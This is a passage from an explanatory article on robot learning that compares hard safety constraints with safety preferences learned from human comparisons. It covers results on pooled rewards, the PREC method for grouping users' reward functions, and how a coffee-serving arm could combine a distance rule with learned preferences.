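The researchers tested two versions on six simulated tasks, with programs giving the answers. On average, the skills caused 2 to 3% as many safety violations as a policy trained on the task reward alone, and earned over 90% as much task reward as a method given the true safety rule. By the same measures, adding the pooled reward to the task reward with equal weight reduced violations to 5% but earned 82% of the task reward. The gap was larger when one group gave ten times as many answers as the others. In that case, adding the pooled reward left 45% of the violations, averaged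 over all the weights tried, compared with 3 to 4% for the skills.

Random mistakes in the answers increased the number of violations but hardly affected task performance, so a developer who monitored only performance might not notice the increase. People may also tolerate different amounts of risk. If one person accepts one second of the mug near their face and another accepts five, they agree only that more than five seconds is too much. Lin and Brown point out that the shared rule is then the most permissive one, which would not protect the first person.

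Giving everyone their own reward function would avoid these compromises, but the developer would have to test a separate policy for each user. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of medical exoskeletons, which need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation in the United States. Their method, PREC, learns a few representative reward functions rather than one for each user.

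In PREC, each user labels a small number of clips as good or bad instead of comparing them. A network first learns to represent behaviour from everyone's clips without using the labels. The method then alternates between assigning each user to the group whose reward function best explains their labels and retraining each group's reward function. Each user also has a small influence on the other groups' reward functions, which keeps a small group's reward function from overfitting its members' mistakes. Finally, the robot learns one policy per group.

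Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking robots with 30 scripted users, who labelled 50 or 100 clips each. They measured the users' average satisfaction, the satisfaction of the least satisfied 30%, and a combined score that penalises inequality. With three or five groups, PREC did better on all three than a single shared policy or methods that modelled each user separately. This generally held when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. However, on a four-legged robot, the least satisfied users averaged only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

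PREC reduces the number of policies to test, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether those policies were safe. The scripted users weighed stability against other features, so a user could care very little about it. Grouping such users together, without any cautious users, could produce a policy that makes the robot fall more often.

### Choosing between rules and learned preferences

A hard constraint works best when the designer can name the danger and the robot can measure it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a robot can calculate the distance to an object from positions, while judging cleanliness takes other evidence. Distance to a face therefore suits a hard constraint better than whether the arm's approach feels threatening. People can judge the approach by comparing clips, even if nobody can write a formula for it.

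A designer who uses a safety constraint has to choose the limit and decide when it applies. A coffee-serving arm that must stay half a metre away from people can never hand someone their mug. The designer could allow the arm to come closer when the person reaches out, but the robot would then have to recognise that gesture reliably. If the limit is wrong, comparisons cannot correct it, because the method ignores any choice that ranks an unsafe trajectory above a safe one.

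When a robot learns a safety preference from comparisons, the designer does not have to write the safety limit, but must make sure that the clips include the dangerous moment and that people can see it. The designer also decides how much weight to give answers about safety, whose answers to combine, and how to test the result.

A robot can use both a fixed rule and comparisons. The coffee arm could discard every path that breaks the distance rule, then use comparisons to choose among the rest. People could still teach it to approach from the front or move slowly near them. If they kept rejecting paths that obey the rule, the designer could ask why and tighten the rule. But comparisons among the remaining paths will not show whether the rule is too strict, so someone also has to review the discarded paths.
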